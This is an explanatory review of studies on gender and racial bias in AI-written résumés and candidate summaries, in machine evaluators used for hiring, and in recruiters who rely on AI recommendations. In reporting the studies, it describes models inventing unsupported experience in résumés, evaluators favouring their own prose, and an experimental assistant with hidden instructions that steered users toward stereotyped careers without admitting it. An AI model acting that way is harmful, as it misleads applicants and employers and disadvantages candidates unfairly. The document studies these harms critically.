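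## Audits that follow model-written résumés and summaries to a machine evaluator

The audits of references and reviews examined only the text, so they could not show whether the wording changes a reader's decision. Several newer audits also give the text to a machine evaluator, which can score thousands of documents in an afternoon. Some employers already use such evaluators to screen applicants.

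### Separating the wording from the name

In the first stage, a model writes a résumé or summary for a man and another for a woman. Researchers remove the names and pronouns, then ask a second model, or the same one again, to score each text. They can also put a gender back in, and it need not match the one in the original prompt. This lets them test all four combinations of text and label. Some invented average scores out of 100 show how it works:

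| | Labelled as a man | Labelled as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Text written for a man | 80 | 78 |
| Text written for a woman | 77 | 75 |

The text written for a woman scores 3 points lower than the text written for a man under either label, so the effect of the wording is 3 points. A woman's label lowers the score by 2 points with either text. A woman who has the model write her résumé and then applies to an employer that screens with it therefore scores 75 where a man scores 80. The 2 points from the label are a direct disparity and the 3 from the wording are systemic, as in the experiments with human recruiters.

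In practice, the effects of wording and label may not simply add together. If an evaluator marked women down for agentic wording, text written for a man would score unusually low under a woman's label, and the table would show that too.

Many audits of hiring models change only the label. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 27 models on 177 occupations. The models favoured female and Black candidates over otherwise comparable male and white ones, and disadvantaged disabled candidates. In the invented table, such an audit would measure only the 2 points, not the other 3.

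### One résumé under eight names

Nghiem and colleagues used both stages in their study of résumé summaries. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from anonymised career histories and official US descriptions of what each job involves, then paired each résumé with three real job adverts. Every résumé appeared under eight names, which suggested a man or a woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 32B) wrote nearly a million summaries.

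Each summary had four sentences. The first three reported the candidate's experience, using only what was in the résumé, and the fourth explained how the candidate suited the job. The models had to call everyone "they", and 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name. An evaluator therefore had to rely almost entirely on the wording.

Much of the text hardly changed with the name. Average length differed by less than one word between groups, and average positivity by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The mix of analytical, managerial, technical and social work in the first three sentences shifted by less than 2 percentage points. These sentences also stayed close to the résumé. One of the researchers reread 50 third sentences that an automatic fact-checker had marked as doubtful. The researcher judged 40 to be fair paraphrases and 3 to contain invented facts.

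The fourth sentence was less stable. Rerunning the model with the same name produced a large change in the sentence's agency score 5% of the time. For the most affected pair of groups, changing the name produced a large change in 9.6% of cases for Gemma, 8.8% for Llama, 7.5% for Qwen and 5.3% for GPT-4o-mini. So names had a visible effect in the three open models and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. The large changes went in both directions about equally often, and no group consistently got the more agentic sentence.

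Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly in the fourth sentence, which is evaluative, but their vocabulary figures complicate this. In all four models, changing the name altered word choice in the third sentence, which is factual, at least as much as in the fourth. The facts stayed accurate, but the models may have mentioned different ones, and the researchers scored agency only in the fourth sentence.

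The comparison with reruns also has a weakness, because a rerun repeats the same prompt while a new name alters it, and any small alteration can change what a model writes. Swapping one White woman's name for another's would have been a better baseline. The researchers report that swapping names between racial groups caused large changes more often than swapping them within a group, which they take as a sign that the models react to race. But the man and the woman in each racial group shared a surname, so a swap within a group also altered less of the prompt.

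### From wording to scores

GPT-4o-mini and Gemma then scored 5,000 sets of eight versions as machine evaluators. Each set described one candidate under the eight names. Each evaluation used either the résumé, Gemma's full summary, or only the summary's fourth sentence.

The table shows how often the eight fit scores for one candidate span 2 points or more out of 10. It also shows the flip rate, the share of name pairs where one version passes a cut-off of 6 and the other fails. Eight names make 28 pairs, so if six versions pass and two fail, 12 pairs (43%) have different outcomes.

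| What the evaluator read | Spread of 2+ points, GPT-4o-mini | Spread of 2+ points, Gemma | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini | Flip rate, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

An evaluator gives much less consistent scores when it sees only the one-sentence verdict than when it sees the résumé. When it sees the whole summary, its scores are about as consistent as with the résumé. The second comparison is more relevant to an employer whose software passes on complete summaries.

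The evaluative fourth sentence still had some influence when GPT-4o-mini also read the summary's three factual sentences. In the tenth of sets where Gemma's fourth sentences differed most in agency, GPT-4o-mini's scores varied by at least 2 points in 34% of sets when it read only that sentence, 15% when it read the whole summary and 7% when it read the résumé. Nghiem and colleagues describe this as framing that partly overrides the facts even when the full résumé is available, but by their own account the evaluator saw only the three factual sentences alongside the fourth. For summaries that GPT-4o-mini wrote, the figures were 15%, 8% and 6%, so the effect may be largely specific to Gemma.

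#### Why averages miss the problem

The evaluators' résumé scores showed a small average bias. GPT-4o-mini gave Black and Hispanic women the highest fit scores and White and Asian men the lowest, although demographic group accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. The average gaps nearly disappeared when the evaluators read summaries instead.

An auditor who compared group averages would approve the summaries, even though the same candidate might pass under one name and fail under another. Suppose that using the name Hannah instead of Eric raises the score by a point on half of all résumés and lowers it by a point on the other half. The two names have the same average score, but half of the women called Hannah lose a point for a reason unrelated to their work. Nghiem and colleagues study this instability because they consider it a harm in itself, whichever group it affects.

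The paper's text reports no significant differences between groups' average scores when GPT-4o-mini scored the fourth sentence alone, but its detailed results show small differences in competence and agency for Gemma's summaries. Group accounted for at most 0.03% of the variation in those scores. The tests treated the eight scores for each candidate as unrelated, which makes a small, consistent gap harder to detect.

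#### Why agency mattered more than subjectivity

To link the scores to the wording, the researchers compared every pair of names for the same candidate. They asked whether a bigger difference in the fourth sentence's agency or subjectivity went with a bigger difference in fit. Subjectivity here means how opinionated the sentence sounds according to a word list, and both measures run from 0 to 1. The fitted equations were:

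- GPT-4o-mini: difference in fit = 0.23 + 1.41 × difference in agency + 0.45 × difference in subjectivity
- Gemma: difference in fit = 0.18 + 2.42 × difference in agency + 0.56 × difference in subjectivity

A half-point difference in agency between two sentences would thus widen the gap between their fit scores by about 0.7 points with GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 points with Gemma. The same difference in subjectivity adds less than 0.3 points. Most name changes altered agency by far less than half a point. Even for the most affected groups, the average difference in Gemma's summaries was about 0.05, which adds roughly 0.1 points, so most of the harm comes from the extreme cases.

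Agency may have mattered more than tone because it is closer to what an employer wants to know. In the summaries for a chief executive post, "staff management" sounds like something the candidate has done, while "the ability to direct staff" could describe someone who has never done it. The difference could also come from how well each was measured. The subjectivity word list misses many changes in phrasing, so it will understate how much tone matters.

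In the regression, differences in agency and subjectivity together explained 9% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's disagreements and 17% of Gemma's. The regression uses the size of each difference and ignores its direction, so it does not show that agentic wording raises a candidate's score. Two sentences that differ in agency may also mention different skills, which may have affected the evaluator's output.

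It is also doubtful that names cause much of the instability. The score comparisons have no rerun baseline, so they mix the effect of a name with a model's ordinary variation. GPT-4o-mini's wording barely changed with names, yet when it was also the evaluator, its fourth sentences led to score spreads of 2 points or more in 13.7% of sets, almost the same as the 14.0% for Gemma's. Between 72% and 88% of the sets that changed sharply under a new name also changed sharply when rerun under the original name.

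Much of the instability is therefore probably random and could hurt any applicant. An employer should worry about a tool that rejects someone because of a randomly chosen verb, but this instability is weak evidence of bias by race or gender.

### Résumés for 98 occupations

Newer models do show a clear gender pattern when they write the whole résumé. The main evidence is *Automating Inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026. Kenza Elass and three colleagues at Bocconi University in Milan registered the experiment two and a half years earlier. The registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), sets out three conditions: the model is told that the applicant is a woman, told that the applicant is a man, or not told the applicant's gender.

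According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models each wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations in the main experiment, for a total of 35,280. Antipov's Russian news report *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026) lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The models then rated how well each applicant suited the job and suggested a salary.

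Women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier was still right 81% of the time about whether the model had written the text for a woman or a man. Random guessing would be right about half the time if the two groups were equal in size.

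The classifier that predicted gender from real academic letters reached at most 68%, but the comparison is weak evidence about whether models stereotype more than people do. Referees describe an actual person, while these models wrote most of a page from little more than an occupation and a gender. A classifier can also use any word that differs between the groups, including words that don't matter to employers.

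#### An average that hides opposite gaps

Across all 98 occupations, women and men got nearly the same scores. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Both results for women are consistent with Heilman's lack of fit model, though the model does not by itself explain why men scored lower in female-dominated occupations.

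The researchers also simulated a first round of screening. In occupations with fewer than 10% women, female applicants were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass. A small difference in scores can have this effect when many candidates are close to the cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve and half of the men pass, a score difference of 0.12 standard deviations lowers the women's pass rate from 50% to 45.2%.

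In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says he thinks the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another, since each study's average depended on which occupations it included. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Wang and colleagues covered even more occupations and still found an overall advantage for women. Carrasco Farré also calls the differences small, but points out that software applying them to thousands of applications could have a large combined effect.

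The researchers may have decided some details of the analysis after the registration. The public part of the registration lists gender differences in the résumés and in screening rates as the main outcomes, but it does not mention salaries or explain how the researchers would group occupations, and the full analysis plan is not public. The main conclusion also changed. An earlier abstract, which Elass lists in *ELASS Kenza CV* under the same title as the registration, states without qualification that the models discriminate against women, while the published results show that this depends on the occupation.

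Independent work in another country, with different CVs, supports the published version. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created more than 14,000 artificial CVs typical of the Mexican labour market, in six occupational categories, and changed only the name and stated gender on each. Truck driver CVs got higher scores when the candidate was presented as a man, and nurse and primary school teacher CVs got higher scores when the candidate was presented as a woman. Because nothing else in the CVs changed, these differences are due only to the name and stated gender.

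#### Two sources of the gap

The Bocconi team separated the effect of stated gender from the effect of wording. Antipov reports that the models scored the same document differently when the researchers changed the stated gender, and that the models' own wording also affected the scores. A woman in a male-dominated occupation could therefore be disadvantaged both when a model writes her résumé and when a model evaluates it.

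When the prompt included details of an applicant's education and experience, the résumés for women and men became more alike, but the bias in scoring remained. Reference letters seem to follow the same pattern, with a smaller agency gap when models worked from a biography. A candidate who gives the model a full work history can probably avoid some of the stereotyped wording, but this will not change how her gender affects a screening tool's score.

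The pay suggestions depended on how the researchers signalled gender. When they stated it outright, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where men's and women's real pay differs most. When a name was the only clue, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 tended to suggest more. An employer cannot assume that a result for one model, or one way of signalling gender, applies to another.

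The gaps in scores and pay come from an experiment with fictional applicants, English text and the American labour market. The experiment did not track real applications, so we cannot use it to estimate how many women lose interviews this way.

Bohren, Hull and Imas's work with language models on gendered recommendation letters can likewise illustrate how systemic discrimination arises, but it can't measure how large that discrimination is in real hiring, where the letters describe people with actual records and employers have other evidence.

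### When the model changes the facts

A model that writes a résumé from scratch also invents jobs and dates, so it can disadvantage a candidate without using any communal words. *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early audit of GPT-3.5, found that the résumés the model wrote for women showed less experience.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had ChatGPT generate résumés for men and women in a range of occupations and then evaluate résumés. The résumés it generated portrayed the women as younger and less experienced than the men. In the evaluations, it rated older men's résumés more highly.

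The first of these results could cause a gap even with an even-handed evaluator. Suppose a model gives women an average of 8 years' experience and men 9, and the evaluator adds 2 points for each year regardless of gender. Women then score 2 points lower on average, and an audit that swapped the names on finished résumés would not detect the gap. This disparity is systemic, but it comes from the experience listed, not the wording, so a study of agentic and communal language has to hold experience constant to avoid confusing the two.

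Applicants are likely to notice a wrong graduation date in their own résumé but less likely to object to "helped" in place of "led", because both words may be accurate. Invented experience therefore matters most when nobody who knows the candidate checks the text.

### Evaluators that prefer a model's prose

A machine evaluator may also respond to who or what wrote the text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models tend to favor résumés they wrote over those written by people or other models, even when the content is of similar quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés.

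In any study that uses a machine evaluator to compare human and model-written narratives, the model-written ones may score higher because they are better or because the evaluator rewards their style. Comparing texts that the same model wrote for a man and a woman avoids the most obvious form of this problem, since both texts get the same advantage.

An evaluator that favors its own style could still create a gender gap unrelated to agency, because a model's prose for men might be closer to its usual style than its prose for women. Researchers can check for this by having several models write and several others evaluate, then testing whether the gap remains when writer and evaluator come from different companies. Nghiem and colleagues took a step toward this by having GPT-4o-mini and Gemma each score summaries written by both models.

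Rewriting can also change who is shortlisted, even with a much simpler evaluator. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) took real résumés and job adverts from before ChatGPT and had three open models rewrite each résumé to match its advert. A program then ranked the applicants by how closely their résumés resembled the advert. One round of rewriting replaced more than half of the top five in a pool of 20. For comparison, ordering the pool at random would replace 75% of the top five on average.

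Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained something the original résumé did not support. Replacing or removing this content undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in match, but more than a third of the original top five were still missing from the top five. Even a truthful rewrite can therefore change an applicant's rank. Pappalardo's evaluator measured similarity rather than quality, and the study did not compare men with women. It therefore shows how sensitive such a ranking is to wording, but not who gains from rewriting.

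### How far a machine can stand in for a human reader

When an employer screens candidates with a language model, the model's score is the outcome that matters, and an audit can measure it directly. A machine evaluator is less reliable as a substitute for a human reader.

A professor can judge only one version of AA's letter without guessing the purpose of the experiment, while a machine evaluator can score all five versions, under both pronouns, hundreds of times without remembering the previous one. Researchers could therefore use a model to try thousands of small wording changes and choose the few that merit an expensive test with people.

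A model processes every word of every document, while a busy recruiter may skim the summary and remember one phrase. The model could therefore be more sensitive than the recruiter to small changes of verb and less sensitive to a striking remark. Human readers also bring outside knowledge and biases to the text. An economist who knows that a referee calls every student brilliant will discount the word, and a manager who dislikes assertive women may penalise wording that a model would reward.

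Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of unrelated people, because the models were trained on overlapping text and may share tendencies. A null result is also weak evidence that wording has no effect on human reviewers. Even if a model gave "might not be the best" and "will be the best" the same score, a search committee could still treat them very differently.

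Researchers could compare machine evaluators with human readers by giving the models the same letters that professors and economists read in the experiments. They could then see whether the models also penalise a blunt criticism and prefer praise for talent to praise for effort. If a model reproduced both results, including their rough size, it would be a reasonable guide to how people might react to other wording. Otherwise, it could still be useful for auditing hiring software, but not for predicting a committee's decisions.

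## Studies of people who judge candidates with AI help

Many employers use AI to describe or rank candidates but leave the decision to a person. Whether a candidate loses the job because of biased wording then depends on how that person reads the text alongside a score, a recommendation and the rest of the file.

### An experiment that would isolate the prose

An experimenter could measure what a narrative adds by showing reviewers the same candidate with the same score and changing only the prose. R., the project engineer from the opening example, could have a score of 8 out of 10 in every version. One group of reviewers would read that R. drove the switch to a new stock system, another would read that R. helped with it, and a third would see only the score. Half of each group would see a man's name and half a woman's. If reviewers who read "drove" invited R. to interview more often than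 those who read "helped", the wording would be the cause.

Changing the score for some reviewers would also show how the effect of the wording compares with that of the score. Suppose raising R.'s score from 7 to 8 increases the share of reviewers who offer an interview from 50% to 58%, and replacing the gentler paragraph with the forceful one increases it from 50% to 54%. The change in wording then has about the same effect as half a point of score. An employer that had equalised men's and women's average scores could use this figure to estimate the gap that the narratives still cause.

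There are no known experiments like this on AI-written summaries, interview reports or performance reviews. The experiments with reference letters changed the wording but gave readers no score to weigh against it. The studies below mostly vary whether a recommendation comes with any text, or which candidates the AI recommends, so they are only indirect evidence about slanted wording.

### Recommendations with and without reasons

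Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran the closest experiment. They recruited 752 people online to play hiring managers. Each candidate was a pair of ratings from 1 to 5, for education and experience, and participants could study ten past hiring decisions to learn what the employer wanted. Participants first decided alone whether to hire the candidate, then saw an AI recommendation and decided again. Each correct decision earned them $0.075.

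After 20 candidates, participants also received a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other two ratings. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so. Participants therefore had good reason to overrule the AI more often from then on.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the recommendations. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw a brief line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all led to it.

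| Reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, same information | Agreed with AI, extra rating | Accuracy gained from extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The brief text made people more willing to follow the AI even when they knew something important that it did not. Disagreements with the AI fell from 22.7% to 18.7% of decisions, a drop of more than one in six. The corresponding rise in agreement, from 77.3% to 81.3%, understates the effect because participants would have agreed with the AI in many cases anyway.

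Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to rely less on their own knowledge, but they also report that it made decisions slightly more accurate before people saw the extra rating. People who are already more accurate have less room to improve, so their smaller gains do not by themselves show that the reasoning made their later decisions worse.

The candidates were also just sets of numbers, with no names or careers, and the reasoning always supported the recommendation. The experiment shows that adding text to a recommendation can increase its influence, but not whether writing "helped" instead of "drove" would change anyone's mind.

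A field experiment with more realistic material had a similar result, although it concerned projects rather than people. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw only an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to make the choice the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection.

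Adding rationales to the AI's recommendations increased compliance further, but decisions were no better than with recommendations alone. Evaluators followed the AI more often when its narrative was persuasive and consistent across criteria. This last finding comes from comparing narratives that already differed, so the persuasive ones may have accompanied easier cases.

Two versions of the study differ on whether narratives help at all. In the conference paper, evaluators with either kind of AI help outperformed those working alone. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes a later version, in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with narratives did not. In both versions, adding narratives to the recommendations made evaluators more likely to follow them but no more accurate.

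*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) comes closer to testing wording itself. Researchers showed people with hiring expertise two model-written summaries of the same candidate and asked which they preferred. The summaries differed in one respect, such as whether they included numbers or how much they stressed the candidate's individual impact. The readers generally had distinct preferences.

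Stressing individual impact is similar to using agentic wording, so this result makes it more plausible that agentic wording matters. But the readers had no score or résumé, and they chose between summaries rather than candidates. A recruiter could find one summary more compelling and still be willing to interview the person described in either.

None of these studies tested narratives that conflict with the score beside them, so we do not know how reviewers respond to a score of 8 out of 10 above a lukewarm paragraph. This case matters most when a developer has corrected the scores but not the narratives.

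### Biased recommendations without any prose

Researchers know more about how people respond to a biased recommendation on its own. In an early experiment, *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) gave online workers eight short biographies and asked them to pick the four people in a given occupation. The other four had a similar job, so a worker might have to tell teachers from professors or surgeons from physicians. Each set had equal numbers of men and women.

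Some workers had no help. Others saw the choices of a neural network, a simpler model based on word counts, or a program that picked at random. The screen looked the same in each case and showed no reasons for the choices.

People followed the simpler model much more than the neural network. When looking for teachers, workers without help were right 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The neural network was right 86% of the time and the simpler model 87%. Workers who saw the neural network's choices reached 61%, about a quarter of the way from unaided accuracy to the model's. Those who saw the simpler model's choices reached 74%, about three-fifths of the way.

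Some models reduced the gender bias in people's final choices and others increased it, but people's bias did not simply match the model's. Peng and colleagues found that when people followed a model less, their decisions could be less accurate but less biased. An employer therefore cannot predict the combined bias of a person and a model by auditing the model alone.

#### Choosing between equally good candidates

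In a later experiment, people followed biased recommendations much more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 choices by 528 people in the United States. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and select three candidates for interview. Two of the qualified candidates were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so the researchers could discard rounds where a participant had not paid attention.

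All the candidates were men. ChatGPT wrote their work histories. For each job, the researchers used the four histories that a separate group of people had rated most similar in quality. Names and membership of student or cultural groups signalled race. The 16 jobs included well-paid ones, such as construction manager, and poorly paid ones, such as housekeeper.

In the first round, participants saw only the résumés. In the other three, they also saw which candidates an AI had supposedly recommended, but no AI-written explanation or score. The researchers set these recommendations themselves. For the moderate level of bias, they imitated three real language models, which had favoured white candidates about three-quarters of the time.

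Since the unqualified candidate did not count, every valid selection of three had either one or two white candidates. The table shows how often white candidates were in the majority.

| Whom the AI favoured | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| Neither group | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates, moderately | 75% | 70% |
| Non-white candidates, moderately | 25% | 23% |
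| White candidates, always | 90% | 85% |
| Non-white candidates, always | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, their choices matched its bias almost exactly. When the AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group in about 90% of their selections.

A participant who wanted three people had to include at least one from each group, so white candidates were not nine times as likely to get an interview. If white candidates are in the majority 90% of the time, each of them has a 95% chance of selection and each non-white candidate has a 55% chance, compared with about 75% for everyone without recommendations. The bias therefore moved each candidate's chance by about 20 percentage points, which is still very large.

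The design probably led people to follow the AI more than they would in many real decisions. The four qualified résumés were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI's choice to break the tie. In Peng and colleagues' task, some answers were wrong, and people ignored much of the advice. But employers often have several strong candidates for one place, and in those cases a small difference in wording could decide the outcome.

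Participants' low opinions of the AI only partly protected them from its bias. Those who thought its recommendations were poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white ones. Those who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when the bias matched the usual stereotypes, but changed them a lot when it reversed them. Wilson and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. The second group may have recognised the familiar bias but missed the unfamiliar one.

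A label can thus have a large effect without any prose. A narrative could hardly add much to 90% agreement, so an experiment on wording would need candidates and recommendations that leave reviewers more room to disagree.

### When the reader edits the draft

A referee who asks a model for a draft letter can replace biased wording, such as gentle verbs, before anyone else reads it. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch such wording, using career plans instead of references.

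In one study, 123 undergraduates each received a short biography of a fellow student and had to write a career plan of at least 200 words. Four biographies each had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote without AI. Others had to consult either a neutral or a biased AI assistant at least three times, and did not know that it had hidden instructions. The neutral assistant had instructions to suggest careers based on experience and skills, without stereotypes. The biased assistant had instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones, without admitting it.

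The researchers measured agentic wording with Wan and Chang's sentence classifier. They also checked whether each plan recommended a gender-stereotypical job, defined as one where more than 60% of American workers in that job share the subject's gender.

| Help with writing | Agentic sentences, men | Agentic sentences, women | Gap | Stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 63.2% | 11.7 points | 45.0% |
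| Neutral assistant | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 points | 39.0% |
| Biased assistant | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24.2 points | 71.4% |

Students using the biased assistant described women in much less agentic terms, while their descriptions of men did not change significantly. They also recommended stereotyped jobs almost as often as the biased model, which did so 74% of the time when it wrote plans by itself.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the biased assistant produced a larger agentic gap than either the neutral assistant or writing alone. The evidence is strong for the comparison with the neutral assistant, where the gaps differ by 21 points. The increase over writing alone is 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 7 points implied by the published test results, so it could be due to chance. The drop in women's scores from 63.2% to 48.1% is significant by itself, as is the rise in stereotyped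 jobs.

The students did not seem to notice the bias. Those with the biased assistant rated its influence on their career recommendations at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for those with the neutral one. Nobody in either group reported an unusual suggestion. Each essay was about one person, so a student had no matching essay to compare it with. A referee writing for one candidate also has no matching letter to compare.

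This assistant was much more biased than assistants in ordinary use seem to be. When it wrote alone, its agentic gap was 1.9 standard deviations, about seven times the gap in ChatGPT's letters from 2023. Hossain and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Wambsganss and colleagues in which an assistant's suggestions for German peer reviews had no measurable gender bias, and neither did the students' writing. The two studies suggest that strong bias in an assistant can carry over into what people write, but they don't show how much of a mild bias remains after editing.

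A professor who has known a student for years may also correct a draft more confidently than an undergraduate who has read one short biography. But a draft's wording can reach the committee without changing what the referee believes about the candidate, since a busy referee may leave a word like "supported" unchanged.

The students who wrote without AI allow a rare comparison between people and a model working from the same facts. Their gap was 11.7 points, while the gap in the neutral assistant's own essays was 1.9. The human figure is very uncertain because the group had only 40 students, and the neutral assistant had instructions to avoid stereotypes. Still, an AI draft could sometimes be less stereotyped than what the person would have written alone.

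### Recruiters in real hiring

Experiments with online workers and students don't reproduce recruiters' professional experience, their incentives or the time they have. Three recent studies looked at recruiters at work, but none varied the wording of a narrative.

#### Searching after the AI

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) used records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of candidates chosen by a program that compares the text of each CV with the job advert. They can work through this list or skip it, and either way they can then search for others.

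The analysis covers 58,765 vacancies and about 1.35 million contacts between April 2023 and July 2025. To judge fairness, the researchers divided the share of qualified women who advanced by the share of qualified men who advanced, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. If recruiters contacted 12% of the qualified women and 15% of the qualified men, for example, the ratio would be 0.8.

Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the program did, and the fairest came from recruiters who looked at the program's suggestions before searching for themselves. This result is more hopeful than the one from Wilson and colleagues, whose participants mostly reproduced the AI's bias.

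The different settings may explain the different results. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so its recruiters had less opportunity to favour men or women directly. They could also add as many candidates as they liked from their own searches, and they viewed about 106 CVs for an average vacancy. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw names and had to choose three of five candidates in four minutes.

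Recruiters decided when to use the suggestions, often according to the industry or how hard the vacancy seemed, so the comparison is not a true experiment. If they used them more for jobs where it is easy to find both men and women, the combined method would look fairer than it is. The study also measured who was contacted, not who was hired. And because the program gave recruiters a list of CVs without a written assessment, the study provides little evidence about the effects of written assessments.

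#### Interview reports

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied reports from AI-led interviews in two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1. Candidates for software jobs talked for 30 to 40 minutes to the AI, which then assessed their skills.

In one experiment, 1,108 candidates for four jobs had completed the interview. The researchers randomly assigned them to recruiters who saw either the résumé alone or the résumé and the interview report. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 34 points.

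The other experiment tested the whole procedure on 34,493 applicants for one junior post. The pass rate was 20 percentage points higher among finalists from the group invited to an AI interview than among finalists chosen from résumés alone. With only 35 finalists in each group and a standard error of 11.8 points, this difference could more easily be due to chance. Three-quarters of those invited never completed the interview, so the finalists may also have been unusually keen.

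The AI's report consisted mainly of ratings: a level from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" for each skill, a total score out of 100 and a score for signs of cheating. It also linked to the video and transcript, but recruiters rarely opened them. These results are therefore not evidence that an AI's prose improves decisions.

The AI's ratings were informative. In the larger experiment, about 21% of the candidates who completed the interview listed a required skill on their résumé but could not demonstrate it to the AI. An independent programmer who checked 60 transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of the skills. When recruiters had the report, they chose people with slightly weaker résumés and stronger demonstrated skills.

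Following an AI's assessment can therefore be good judgement. How often people agree with the AI does not by itself show whether they are learning from it or deferring to it, which is why Aka and colleagues compared the candidates' later results. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1, so a test by researchers with no link to the platform would be valuable.

#### The feeling of control

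Most recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed insisted that they made the decisions themselves, but some described delegating a good deal of the decision-making. One has an AI agent screen applicants and moves the 15% it approves to interview "almost blindly". She still feels in control because she is responsible and the bot does only what she tells it. Another does not double-check the applicants her filter rejects.

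Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because it also shapes the standard against which recruiters judge candidates. One recruiter feeds conversations with hiring managers into Gemini, which helps produce the interview questions and scoring guide. If that guide rewards "ownership" and "drive", a summary full of communal wording will look weak even before anyone compares it with another.

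Such influence can also correct a human bias. One executive was reluctant to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the person. She changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who had also done well on a take-home test.

Interviews cannot measure how often AI changes a decision, and people who agree to discuss their use of AI may not be typical. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn to find 19 of their 22 participants. The experiments also give a reason to be cautious about the recruiters' confidence, since participants who dismissed an AI's recommendations still followed many of them, and students who absorbed its stereotypes did not notice.

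### Whether prose sways people more than a number

There are several reasons to expect a narrative to have more influence than a score, and the evidence for them varies.

The best supported explanation for the influence of prose is that it gives reviewers reasons they can repeat. A recruiter who has to defend a shortlist can tell the hiring manager that R. delivered a project two weeks early, but if the recruiter only says "8 out of 10", the manager may ask what R. did to earn it. In both Chen and colleagues' experiment and the one on innovation proposals, people agreed more with recommendations that came with text. Some recruiters also copy AI summaries into a candidate's file, so the next reader can see the model's phrases unchanged. No study has checked whether reviewers use those phrases when they argue for a candidate.

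Vivid detail could make one candidate easier to remember than another, but there is little evidence for this. Based on earlier research on persuasion, Chen and colleagues expected longer text to persuade more, but their brief and extensive versions worked equally well. Longer text is not necessarily more vivid, though, and three arguments about ratings for education and experience are hardly vivid. The preference test in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* included summaries with and without numbers, but did not measure what readers remembered.

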